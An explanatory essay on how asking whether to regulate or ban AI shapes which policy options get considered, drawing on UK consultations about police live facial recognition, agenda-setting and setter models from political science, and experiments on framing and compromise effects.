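# Regulate or Ban: How the Question Asked Shapes Which AI Policies Are Considered

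## What the regulate-or-ban question is

A government facing a new technology can ask how people should use it, or whether anyone should use it at all. The regulate-or-ban question concerns how starting with one of these questions rather than the other affects which policies are considered. Critics of the language of "responsible" AI suspect that it leads people to assume AI will be used, so a ban drops out of the debate before anyone has argued against it. Others answer that bans are often missing from the debate because few people want them or no one could enforce them.

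Police use of live facial recognition illustrates the difference. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist. According to the UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), police systems immediately delete images that match no one, and an officer decides whether to approach a possible match.

Suppose a legislator asks which safeguards should govern police use of this technology. Possible answers are that a senior officer should approve each deployment, that the watchlist should hold only people wanted for serious crimes, or that an independent laboratory should test the software for racial bias. Someone who thinks police should not have the technology at all can only reject the question. If the legislator instead asks whether police should have it, the possible answers are yes, no, not yet, and only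 for certain purposes. This question allows for refusal, but a bare yes does not decide any of the safeguards.

People who responded to the Home Office take up both questions. Webster (2026), writing as the official who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, hopes in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* for a law that "enables the appropriate and responsible use" of the technology. The charity Privacy International, in its *Submission to the UK Home Office Consultation* (2026), first asks whether police should deploy such technologies at all. It answers no for live facial recognition in public spaces, arguing that scanning everyone who walks past can never be proportionate. Other groups take positions in between. The civil liberties organisation Liberty, in *Facial recognition*, wants an independent authority to approve every live deployment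 beforehand. The monitoring group Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, calls for at least a halt to the rollout until the government meets conditions on data protection.

### Frames, choice sets and defaults

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem and therefore which remedies seem to fit. The same figure can be used in two different frames. London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. In the Home Office consultation, the policing minister cites this number as a sign of the technology's value and treats the problem as how to use it confidently on a larger scale. Privacy International compares the arrests with the more than three million people scanned in London in a year, and treats the scanning itself as the problem.

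A responsible-deployment framing, such as Webster's phrase, takes use of the technology as given and leaves open only which safeguards should accompany it. Much writing on AI policy makes a similar assumption. In *Deciding How to Respond*, for example, Fourie (2025) reviews work on "responsible AI" and finds that it concentrates on identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. Fourie criticizes this work for neglecting the benefits of AI, and hardly discusses bans in making that criticism. A framing may therefore exclude permissive options as well as restrictive ones, and anyone looking for missing options should consider both.

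The agenda is the set of problems and options that decision-makers are actively considering, and political scientists have long studied how options get on to it. The choice set is the narrower set of options from which a voter, survey respondent, committee or conference can choose. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) for its facial recognition law has a choice set of two, keeping the existing legal framework or creating a new one, and police keep the technology under both.

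The default is what happens if no one reaches a decision. The burden of proof falls on the side that wants to change it. In Britain the default is continued use, because without a new law the police carry on under the old ones. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, considered the opposite default, which they call "unlawfulness by default". A firm would have to show that its AI was secure, accurate and non-discriminatory before deploying it, so a deadlock would keep the product off the market.

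One argument for this reversal is about timing. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) discuss the Italian data protection authority's 2023 orders prohibiting the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT. Many people had already come to rely on the chatbots, and users reported distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were justified, but argue that by then the regulator risked harming people whether it acted or not. Demanding proof in advance also has drawbacks. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of permits in American administrative law, observes that permits act as barriers to entry, because paperwork and legal fees burden small firms most, while a company that already holds a permit can renew it fairly easily. Biber and Ruhl argue that case-by-case review is worthwhile where the possible harms or benefits of an activity are large.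 Much of the dispute over defaults for AI is therefore about how large the harms are.

### From no rule to total ban

At least five other options lie between leaving a technology alone and banning it. Most of the examples below concern police facial recognition, so that only the rule changes from one example to the next. The example for conditions of use is the British government's current plan, from the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The example of a total ban comes from *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of the AI policies of open-source software projects, some of which refuse any contribution made with AI.

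| Option | What it does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leaves use to general law | A spam filter, which carries essentially no duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Disclosure | Obliges users or developers to publish information | Police publish the number of deployments and misidentifications (Privacy International) |
| Conditions of use | Allows use that keeps to set rules | Police scan faces only where they believe wanted people could be present (Home Office) |
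| Licensing before use | Forbids use until someone approves it | An independent authority approves each live deployment (Liberty) |
| Moratorium | Forbids use until a date, or until someone meets stated conditions | The rollout stops until the government meets data-protection conditions (Statewatch) |
| Ban on a defined use | Forbids one use and leaves others | Police may not use live facial recognition in public spaces (Privacy International) |
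| Total ban | Forbids the technology wherever the rule applies | A software project accepts no AI-made contributions (*You can contribute if you*) |

The order is rough, because strictness also depends on how much a rule covers and whether it is binding. For example, Privacy International wants, among other things, a ban on identifying people around polling stations. That ban alone would stop far fewer deployments than a licensing authority that refused most applications.

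Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, catalogued provisions in places that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. The prohibitions they found address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. Only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law, and a ban in a strategy document may restrain nobody. Breaching ordinary regulatory conditions can also lead to an enforceable ban. Under the British plan, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a non-compliant police force from using the technology.

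### Where regulation and prohibition overlap

Lawyers use "regulation" to include bans, which complicates the position "regulate, don't ban." Biber and Ruhl describe a single range of regulatory measures running from exemptions through permits to prohibitions, so on their view a ban is the strictest form of regulation. The EU's AI Act likewise puts duties for high-risk systems and a list of forbidden practices in one statute.

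A licence is a ban with exceptions. Biber and Ruhl define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. Under a general permit, in their terms, people may carry on with an activity unless the agency withdraws its approval, while under a specific permit no one may begin until the agency approves. What people ordinarily call regulation therefore includes both rules that allow an activity by default and rules that prohibit it by default.

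Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, want British law on the restrictive side of that line. Under their proposal, specified kinds of biometric analysis would be an offence unless the police, or anyone else doing law-enforcement work, met the legal requirements. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, their model, treats certain kinds of surveillance the same way. High-risk activities would need advance approval from an independent regulator, and some techniques, such as emotion detection, would stay off limits because they lack scientific grounding. The proposal combines a ban with safeguards, so it would not fit either answer in a poll that asked people to choose between the two.

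A moratorium can give way to permitted use or to a permanent ban. The halt that Statewatch proposes would end if the government met the conditions and become permanent if it never did. Even a ban with no end date may be provisional in practice. Among the software projects in *You can contribute if you* that refuse AI contributions, 16 cite unsettled copyright law and 8 object on ethical principle, while others complain of poor quality and the burden on maintainers. Some of these projects might reconsider if AI output improved or the law became clearer, though those with ethical objections are less likely to.

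The same study gives a reason to keep some distinction between regulating and banning. It treats "regulated" as a position with its own logic, not as a softer version of "prohibited". Projects that prohibit AI contributions rule them out as a category, while projects that regulate them ask contributors to understand the work and take responsibility for it. An applicant can win a licence by meeting its conditions, even if few manage to, but nothing an applicant shows can win permission under a categorical ban, so opponents have to argue for repeal of the rule itself.

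A choice between "regulate" and "ban" can hide the options in between as well as the ban. A person who dislikes total bans will choose "regulate", and an official can read that answer as support for anything from a yearly count of deployments to a licensing authority that refuses nearly everyone. A person who wants a moratorium has no obvious answer. *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale for the LPE Project, separates researchers who try to improve existing AI systems from those who ask whether anyone should use them at all. Yet Pasquale describes the second group as wanting a ban on facial recognition or, failing that, licences only for socially productive uses. Pasquale also regards the two groups as largely complementary so far, because resistance to deployment has given the first group time to work.

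### Three claims and the cases that test them

The charge against responsible-deployment framings contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that people who hear a question about safeguards become less favourable to a ban than people who hear one about whether to allow the technology. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning people to different wordings and comparing their answers.

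A separate claim is that framing changes which options policymakers consider. The evidence is in consultations, reports, questionnaires and draft treaties, but it is hard to tell why an option is missing from them. Officials may have overlooked a ban because of how they posed the problem, considered and rejected it, or judged that the public would not want it. In a Home Office-commissioned survey of 3,920 adults, 8% called live facial recognition for crime "never acceptable". A ban may also be missing because no one could carry it out. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining advanced AI, treats the capacity to impose restrictions as something governments could lose. It considers a regime that would limit the computing power developers may use to train a model and require large clusters of AI chips to be kept in monitored data centres. Without such preparations, a ban could be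 listed as an option even though governments could not carry it out.

The most consequential claim is that framing changes outcomes, meaning the rules that governments adopt and enforce. Lists of the policies under consideration are an imperfect guide to those rules. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, recounts that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the government lifted the restriction only on 30 June. The United States therefore had something close to a ban on the two models for more than two weeks, even though the order had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

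Most of the evidence on lists and outcomes comes from four debates. Some American cities have banned police use of facial recognition, while Britain has moved towards rules for using it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a small number of AI uses and regulates many more. Governments have argued for over a decade about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Since 2023, scientists and campaigners have proposed pausing or banning work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Legal definitions of both terms vary. A Californian statute that Schwab and colleagues describe defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whereas a definition that Fourie quotes depends on whether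 a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

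## How agendas and voting rules keep options out

A legislature votes on only a few of the policies it could adopt. Most of the rest drop out earlier, when officials draft a consultation, a committee chair picks the witnesses, or a minister decides what goes into a bill. Around 1960, American political scientists began to argue that power over this early stage matters as much as power over the votes. Their theories, and later ones that built on them, mostly concern schools, pesticides and town government. But each gives a reason why a ban on some use of AI might be missing from a debate, and some suggest when it might return.

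### Defining the dispute

Schattschneider (1960) begins *The Displacement of Conflicts* with the fact that people can disagree about countless things, but only a few of their disagreements can become political fights at a time. Each dispute divides the public along a different line. When one dispute replaces another, former allies end up on opposite sides and a new majority forms, even if nobody has changed their mind. Politicians therefore compete over which dispute to have as well as who wins it. Schattschneider concludes that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

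In a hypothetical city council of 100 members debating police facial recognition, 30 want a ban, 30 want strict licensing and 40 want light rules. If the question is whether safeguards should be strict or light, the supporters of a ban join the supporters of licensing and win 60 to 40, but the police keep the technology. If the question is whether to ban it, the ban probably loses 70 to 30. A proposal to stop using the technology until the city has a licensing law could reunite the 60. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to look for a question that brings in members who are worried but don't want a ban, and their opponents have a reason to keep the debate on safeguards.

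Schattschneider thought a faction had less to fear from its declared opponents than from a larger, unrelated quarrel that drew the public's attention away. A campaign to ban some use of AI could fail this way, without anyone answering its arguments, if legislators came to see AI policy mainly as a race against a foreign rival. A more direct way to stop a conflict from developing is to provide no arena for it, or no public body with the power to act on it. A city council can tell its own police to stop scanning faces, but no existing body can readily forbid developers in every country to train a larger model. If Schattschneider is right, bans will get a hearing mostly where some institution already has the authority to impose them.

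Schattschneider wrote about parties and factions, and in a 1993 article the political communication scholar Robert Entman described a similar selection within a single speech or news report. For Entman, to frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. These elements tend to come together. A writer who defines the problem with facial recognition as false matches suggests that poor testing is the cause and better testing is the remedy. The writer doesn't have to argue against a ban, because a ban looks like an excessive response to a testing problem. Entman held that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. If so, a responsible-deployment framing should make people less likely to think of a ban, even when it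 doesn't change their beliefs about the technology. Researchers have tested effects of this sort by varying the wording that people read.

The cause is often the most contested of Entman's elements. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, a reprint of a much older article), Stone connects the stories people tell about causes with the problems that governments take up. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, summarises Stone's four kinds of story. Accidental causes are matters of fate or luck, such as hurricanes. Intentional causes are knowingly harmful acts, such as a company choosing profit over controlling its pollution. Inadvertent causes are deliberate acts with unforeseen side effects, and mechanical causes work through a machine or an organisation that does what somebody designed it to do.

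If police stop an innocent person after a false match, the remedy depends on what went wrong. If a camera failed, it can be repaired. If the police did not foresee that the software would make more mistakes with some groups than with others, they need better testing and training. Neither explanation gives much reason for a ban. But if the complaint is that the system scans everyone who walks past, as its designers intended, a ban becomes a natural remedy, because greater accuracy would not remove that harm. A ban also fits if a police force bought the system to identify people at protests. Stone's categories therefore suggest that opponents of a ban will describe harms as errors and supporters will describe them as part of the design, though both may be right about different harms.

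### Proposals that people keep to themselves

An option can also be missing because the people who want it do not ask for it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) describe a "nondecision-making situation", in which a community's dominant values, accepted procedures and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguish this from deciding not to act. If nobody on a council dares to raise a ban, the council has not made a decision, as it would have by debating the ban and voting it down.

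Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of "Springdale", a pseudonym for a small American town. The school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet. Nobody had refused them anything, and a researcher who studied only the town's votes would have found no conflict over the schools.

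A civil servant who would prefer to ban some use of AI may propose an annual audit instead, expecting the minister to reject anything stronger. For the same reason, a charity answering a consultation on safeguards may ask for strict licensing rather than a ban. If such nondecisions are common, more people should favour a ban in private than propose one in public, and the gap should be widest where people risk losing influence or funding if their proposal fails. Interviews and anonymous surveys could reveal this gap.

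Bachrach and Baratz also write that when a suppressed issue breaks through, defenders of the existing order are likely to use openly and deliberately the rules and values that had kept it quiet without anyone's effort. They had in mind the demands of Black Americans in the South in the early 1960s. In an AI debate, this would mean that objections about jurisdiction, scope or procedure multiply only once a ban has a real chance.

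Critics doubted that anyone could study an event that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz answered that although a nondecision is invisible, researchers can observe the grievance and the practices that suppress it. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argues that the concept of a nondecision fails to separate options that somebody covertly suppressed from options that lost out through a general bias in how an institution works, and that the ordinary study of decisions can do everything the concept demands. The distinction matters for bans because the two cases leave different evidence and call for different responses. If lobbyists persuaded a ministry to delete a ban from a draft, there should be a deleted paragraph and somebody responsible for deleting it. If officials just follow a template in which they list risks and then safeguards, there may be no one to blame, and a new template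 might be enough to bring the ban into consideration.

### Proposals that are not ready

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon explained agendas with less emphasis on power and more on timing. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, summarises the theory and applies it to American AI policy. Kingdon described three "streams" that run partly independently. In the problem stream, events and statistics make a condition that people had tolerated seem like a problem that demands action. In the policy stream, specialists develop and revise proposals, and those that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people judging them. The political stream consists of public opinion, interest-group activity and changes of government. A proposal reaches the agenda when somebody joins all three, usually during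 a short favourable period that Kingdon called a policy window.

The theory implies that a scandal alone will not put a ban on the agenda. Somebody must already have drafted one, with a definition of what it covers, a list of exceptions and a way to enforce it. Companies and standards bodies draft audits, tests and codes of practice as part of their ordinary work, so if supporters of a ban have no draft ready when a scandal breaks, the result will probably be another safeguard. The same is likely when a government that favours a ban comes to power without a workable text.

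Schiff examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. He coded the problems and solutions each one mentioned to see whether the documents served traditional goals, such as economic growth and military strength, or social and ethical ones. General statements paid a striking amount of attention to ethics, but the concrete proposals paid much less. Most of them were for research funding, access to data, a larger skilled workforce and responses to military concerns. Calls for public participation appeared almost everywhere in the documents, but the specific recommendations mostly named experts from industry or government.

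Schiff suggests that Kingdon's criteria may explain part of this pattern. Privacy seems open to technical fixes, which could help privacy proposals survive, while measures against inequality might conflict with American policymakers' values. Schiff presents these explanations as preliminary, and the documents predate mass-market chatbots. Schiff did not set out to count bans, but identifies a form of argument that would leave little room for them. The documents present several ethical concerns, including trust and transparency, partly as a means of getting consumers to adopt AI. If officials justify a safeguard as a way to promote use, a ban would defeat its purpose.

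### How excluded options return

The theories so far mainly explain why agendas stay the same. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for what became a standard book on agendas, Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain why they sometimes change very fast. They collected data on eight issues in twentieth-century America, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. In the mid-1950s many Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. In 1957 Department of Agriculture officials persuaded others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed pesticide from the air over almost all of the South. Within two decades Americans associated nuclear power with danger, and pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

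Baumgartner and Jones explain such reversals by the interaction between a policy's image, which is how people understand it, and its venue, which is the body that decides on it. During a wave of enthusiasm for a technology, an industry and sympathetic officials build institutions that promote it, and those institutions can remain in control for decades. Every policy has competing images, but public attention tends to settle on one at a time. If attention moves to the unfavourable image, other bodies begin to claim authority over the issue, and some are more willing than the original body to accept the critics' view. Opponents who have lost in one venue can try another, and a federal system has many.

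A ban that nobody has discussed for years might therefore become a serious proposal within months. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* argues that the same institutions and rules generally produce both many small adjustments and a significant number of radical departures. A long period in which officials discuss only safeguards is thus weak evidence that they will never discuss a ban. The theory also suggests that a police oversight committee whose members work with the police every month is less likely to take up a ban than an elected council or a court considering the technology for the first time. A company that faces a ban in one state may also try to change the venue by asking a national legislature to take over the whole subject.

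However, a bad image does not guarantee a ban. Baumgartner and Jones discuss drug abuse and child abuse, which no politically respectable group defends, yet policies on them range from education and treatment to criminal punishment. Smoking's image has also worsened, but American adults can still buy cigarettes. A change of image seems more likely to get a ban discussed than adopted.

### The agenda-setter model

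Suppose that supporters of a ban fail to get it discussed, and the legislature must choose between a mild rule and no rule. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, work out mathematically how much power this gives to the person who writes the proposal. In their main case, a superintendent proposes a local school budget, which voters can accept or reject but not change. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law has fixed in advance, which in some places is zero. Where it is zero, voters who want a moderate budget will approve a large one, because they prefer it to closed schools. The superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

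Romer and Rosenthal call the person with this power the setter. The setter's advantage grows as the default gets worse for the voters. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition.

The same reasoning applies to rules on AI. Suppose restrictiveness is measured on a scale from 0 (free use, the default) to 10 (a total ban). Each legislator has a preferred point on the scale and favours the option nearest to it. The median legislator is the one in the middle when legislators are ordered by their preferred points. Under majority rule, whichever of two options the median legislator favours will win. Suppose the median legislator wants 7, a strict rule, and the minister who writes the bill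 wants 2, a mild one.

The minister offers 2, which the legislature can only accept or reject. The median legislator accepts because the offer is 5 away from their preferred rule, while free use is 7 away. The minister gets exactly the rule he or she prefers, although more than half of the legislators wanted something much stricter.

Suppose a member can also put a total ban to the vote. The ban is only 3 away from the median's 7, so it would defeat an offer of 2. To beat the ban, the minister has to come within 3 of the median by offering just above 4. The legislature then passes the minister's bill instead of the ban, but the rule is about twice as strict as it would have been if nobody could have proposed the ban.

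Making prohibition the default has the same effect. If the technology stays forbidden until the legislature agrees on something else, the median legislator will refuse any offer more than 3 away from 7. The minister would much rather have a rule at 4 than a total ban, and so offers 4. The median legislator is indifferent between 4 and the ban, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Nobody has to propose a ban here, because the ban stays in place if the legislature fails to agree.

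| Default | Rival option that members can vote for | What the minister offers | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use (0) | None | 2 | 2 |
| Free use (0) | Total ban (10) | Just above 4 | About 4 |
| Free use (0) | Ban with narrow exceptions (8) | Just above 6 | About 6 |
| Total ban (10) | None | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate existing rules (3) | None | Nothing | 3 |

A ban with narrow exceptions, at 8, leads to a stricter final rule than a total ban, at 10, because the near-ban is closer to what the median wants and so harder to beat. Campaigners who care most about the final rule may therefore gain more by proposing the near-ban. When moderate rules at 3 already exist, the minister does best to propose nothing, because the median would reject anything looser and the minister does not want anything stricter.

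A ban that has too little support makes no difference in this model. If the median wanted 5 instead of 7, a total ban would be 5 away and the minister's offer of 2 would be only 3 away, so the minister could ignore the ban even if it was on the table. With these numbers, the ban affects the rule only if the median wants something above 6, because only then would a majority choose the ban over the minister's preferred rule.

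A setter who favours prohibition has the same power. Suppose the minister wants a total ban, free use is the default and the median again wants 7. If the only choice is between a ban and free use, the median accepts the ban, because it is 3 points from the median's preferred position and free use is 7 points away. If a member could also propose a moderate rule at 5, the minister would have to soften the proposal to just below 9 to beat it. People who want conditional permission therefore have as much reason to worry about a choice between a ban and nothing as supporters of a ban have to worry about a choice between mild safeguards and nothing.

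The voting rule can matter more than any of this. If every member has to agree and free use is the default, a single member who wants 0 can block any restriction, and adding a ban to the list gives that member no reason to compromise. The talks on autonomous weapons come close to this case because they proceed by consensus. If prohibition is the default, a single member who wants 10 can keep the ban in place under the same rule.

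### Where the model's assumptions fail

Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote in which everyone takes part and voters do not bargain with each other. They also assume that the setter knows what every voter wants, cannot control the default, and is the only one who can make a proposal. As they acknowledge, these conditions fit a school-budget referendum better than they fit most legislatures. Legislators can trade votes, form coalitions and draft their own alternatives. A California-style ballot initiative lies somewhere in between, because members of the public can propose one but the cost of doing so limits the number of proposals.

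A legislator who votes sincerely picks the option they prefer at each stage, while one who votes strategically may support a worse option now to get a better result in a later vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that earlier theorists had found agenda-setters to be nearly all-powerful when everyone votes sincerely, and considerably weaker when everyone votes strategically. But those theorists had considered only one way of arranging the votes. When the article allows for the other arrangements that are common in parliaments, strategic voting still gives experienced legislators some protection against a setter, but less than the earlier results had suggested.

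A legislature's choice also depends on whether it expects to vote again. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extend their model to uncertain turnout and to a series of elections. A legislature that expects another AI bill next year can more easily reject a weak one this year, since free use would then last only for some months. The threat of free use is stronger if the next chance to pass a bill is a decade away, or if a technology spreads so fast that the legislature could not easily restrict it later.

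The default may also change. When the US Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, it changed what was permitted without a vote in Congress. A minister who can tighten or loosen the rules this way has more power than the model allows for.

A single scale also hides much of what people disagree about. Two legislators might both want a 7, one because the software misidentifies people and the other because the police keep the images for too long. A bill that dealt only with accuracy would satisfy only the first. A moratorium is particularly hard to place on the scale, because it is as strict as a ban while it lasts but may be followed by unrestricted use.

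The ban also affects the bargain only if legislators believe it can be enforced. Suppose they expect developers to evade a total ban so widely that it would restrict use no more than a rule at 1. The median legislator is 6 away from that result and only 5 away from the minister's offer of 2, so the offer wins and the ban, though on the ballot, has no effect on the bargain.

Agenda control can also be defended. Romer and Rosenthal show that open competition between proposals can fail to produce a decision, because one majority may prefer a first proposal to a second, another the second to a third, and yet another the third to the first. A setter who limits the choice always produces a decision, and does so quickly. Leaving options out is therefore a normal part of reaching a decision, and an omission is an abuse only if something else is wrong with it.

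### When a ban is missing for lack of support

Officials may leave out a ban because few people want it, nobody knows how to enforce it, or it would destroy benefits that most people value. They leave out thousands of other unpromising ideas for such reasons. On this explanation, people talk about responsible deployment because they have already decided that a technology is worth having, and changing their language would not change their decision. Kingdon's theory fits this explanation, since he expected specialists to drop proposals that are infeasible or unacceptable.

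The absence of a ban cannot show which explanation is right. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), an earlier article by Bachrach and Baratz, illustrates this with a dispute about New Haven, Connecticut. The political scientist Robert Dahl found that a citizens' commission there neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and concluded that it had virtually no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose. Dahl himself had noted how skilful the mayor was at judging what it would accept. Similarly, a ministry may never propose a ban on some use of AI because nobody demands one, or because companies are so influential that it does not dare.

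*power and luck* (2012), a critique of rational-choice theories of power, reports that Brian Barry defines power as the extent to which a person can change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction they want. Someone without power can still get the outcome they want if it would have happened anyway. An AI company that opposes a ban and never faces one may therefore have been powerful or merely lucky. To find out which, we have to ask what would have happened if someone had put the ban on the list of options.

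The most direct test is therefore to add the ban and keep everything else the same. Researchers can do this with survey respondents or with groups that negotiate a rule, as long as they describe the ban's drawbacks and enforcement as fairly as the safeguards. If few people choose the ban and the agreed rule does not change, lack of support is the better explanation for the ban's absence. If many choose it, or if it loses but the agreed rule becomes stricter, leaving it out mattered. In the agenda-setter model, a losing ban can make the rule stricter only if a majority would choose the ban over the rule on offer, so knowing that people prefer a ban to unrestricted use is not enough to predict this effect.

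Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from cases where the question changed for reasons unrelated to what people wanted. Romer and Rosenthal proposed such a test using school budgets in Oregon. Each district had a spending limit that it could not exceed without a vote, and the limit was based on a figure from 1916, raised by 6% a year. Districts with similar schools and voters therefore had very different defaults. If agenda setters have power, districts with low defaults should approve larger budgets, whereas the default should not matter if proposals compete for the median voter's support. A comparable case for AI would be two similar cities, one of which happens to have an old law requiring the council's approval for any new police equipment.

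In most real comparisons, the causes are harder to separate. A council that debates a ban may represent residents who already distrusted the police, and that distrust would explain both the debate and its result. Timing helps to distinguish the causes. If a ban reaches the agenda soon after a new committee chair or a new venue takes over, while public opinion and the technology stay much the same, control of the agenda probably kept it out before. If the ban appears only after opinion has shifted or enforcement has become cheaper, it was probably absent earlier because it lacked support or wasn't feasible. Drafts and minutes showing that officials estimated the cost of a ban and rejected it are evidence that they considered it on its merits, though their recorded reasons may differ from their actual ones.

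Frames may also shape opinion itself. *Two Faces of Power* quotes Dahl's concession that an elite might influence ideas so thoroughly that large parts of a community would come to share its norms, producing a kind of false consensus. Low support for a ban might then be a result of years of talk about responsible use. But if every lack of support counts as a product of framing, the claim is impossible to refute. Dahl still wanted evidence from particular decisions, and that seems a reasonable demand here. People who suspect a false consensus about AI should be able to say beforehand what would change opinion, such as a week of hearing both sides argue about a ban, and accept the result if opinion does not change.

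Officials seldom work out how to enforce an option they are not considering. A ban left off the agenda therefore has no budget, inspectors or legal definition, and it looks impractical beside safeguards that have all three. Some bans would be impractical however much work went into them, but others may look impractical only because nobody has done that work. The experience of places that have enforced a similar ban can help show which kind a proposed ban is.

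## Experiments on frames and on the options people are offered

An experiment can test whether leaving out a ban matters by including it in the policy options shown to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The two groups should start with similar opinions, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the options they were shown. But most experiments on AI policy vary the text people read before answering, and hardly any vary the options. Older experiments on shopping and protest movements offer some clues about what adding a ban might do.

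### How wording changes choices

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% took the certain option when it was described as 400 people dying.

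Tversky and Kahneman described the same choice in two ways, so people had no good reason to answer differently. Asking what safeguards a technology needs is a different question from asking whether to permit it. Someone can consistently want the police not to use facial recognition and want it strictly tested if they do. Different levels of support for restrictions on the two questions therefore don't by themselves show that respondents were inconsistent or that a pollster misled them.

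Most research on political framing concerns this looser kind, in which different texts draw attention to different considerations. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman pointed out that people in a democracy usually hear more than one side, and found that competing frames often weaken each other. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested this with messages about AI on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read a sentence that presented AI as a way to make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and some read a sentence about its dangers, including the end of humanity. Others read both sentences or neither. All participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research publicly, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether".

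Bingaman and colleagues combined the three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a small but statistically significant difference. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read neither sentence. People who read both averaged 2.55, which fits the idea that competing frames cancel out, but the separate effects were too small to test that idea properly. Because the score combines the question about a ban with the other two, we can't tell from it whether the sentences changed support for a ban in particular.

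### Does asking for a ban help moderate regulation?

Some campaigners argue that demanding a ban makes strict regulation look reasonable by comparison, while others fear that it makes every restriction look extreme.

Research on consumers gives the first view some support. In 1989 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson described a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people choosing between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240 split evenly. When other people could also choose a camera at about $470, 57% took the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. If every buyer had a fixed ranking of the cameras, adding a third could not have increased the middle camera's share. Simonson's explanation was that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can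 easily justify.

If a list of policies runs from yearly statistics to licensing, adding a ban makes licensing a middle option instead of the strictest. In the agenda-setter model, a ban changes the final rule only if a majority would choose it over the rule on offer. A compromise effect, in which people favour middle options, could make the rule stricter even if hardly anyone wanted the ban, because the ban would change how people compared the other options. But unlike a shopper choosing a camera alone, a legislator also hears from opponents, who may say that licensing is a first step towards the ban.

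*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that are closer to politics. A radical flank is a group within a movement that makes more extreme demands or uses more extreme methods than the others. In the larger experiment, about 1,650 people read about a climate group and then about a second group, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. Everyone read the same description of the second group, but the first group's demands and methods varied. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

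Violent methods raised support for the second, moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. The extreme demand had no significant effect. Support averaged about 71 whether the other group wanted to end fossil fuels in 15 years or in one. With this many participants, a true effect of more than about three points in either direction would be surprising. In the other experiment, on about 1,100 people, a radical demand to end all human consumption of animals and animal products made people identify somewhat more with a moderate animal-welfare group, but again did not significantly change their support for it.

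The demand to end fossil fuels within a year, the closest thing in these experiments to a call for a ban, hurt the group that made it but neither helped nor hurt the moderates. In the animal-rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 out of 7 when it wanted better farm conditions and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. A charity that calls for a ban on some use of AI might therefore lose some of its own supporters without reducing support for its more cautious allies.

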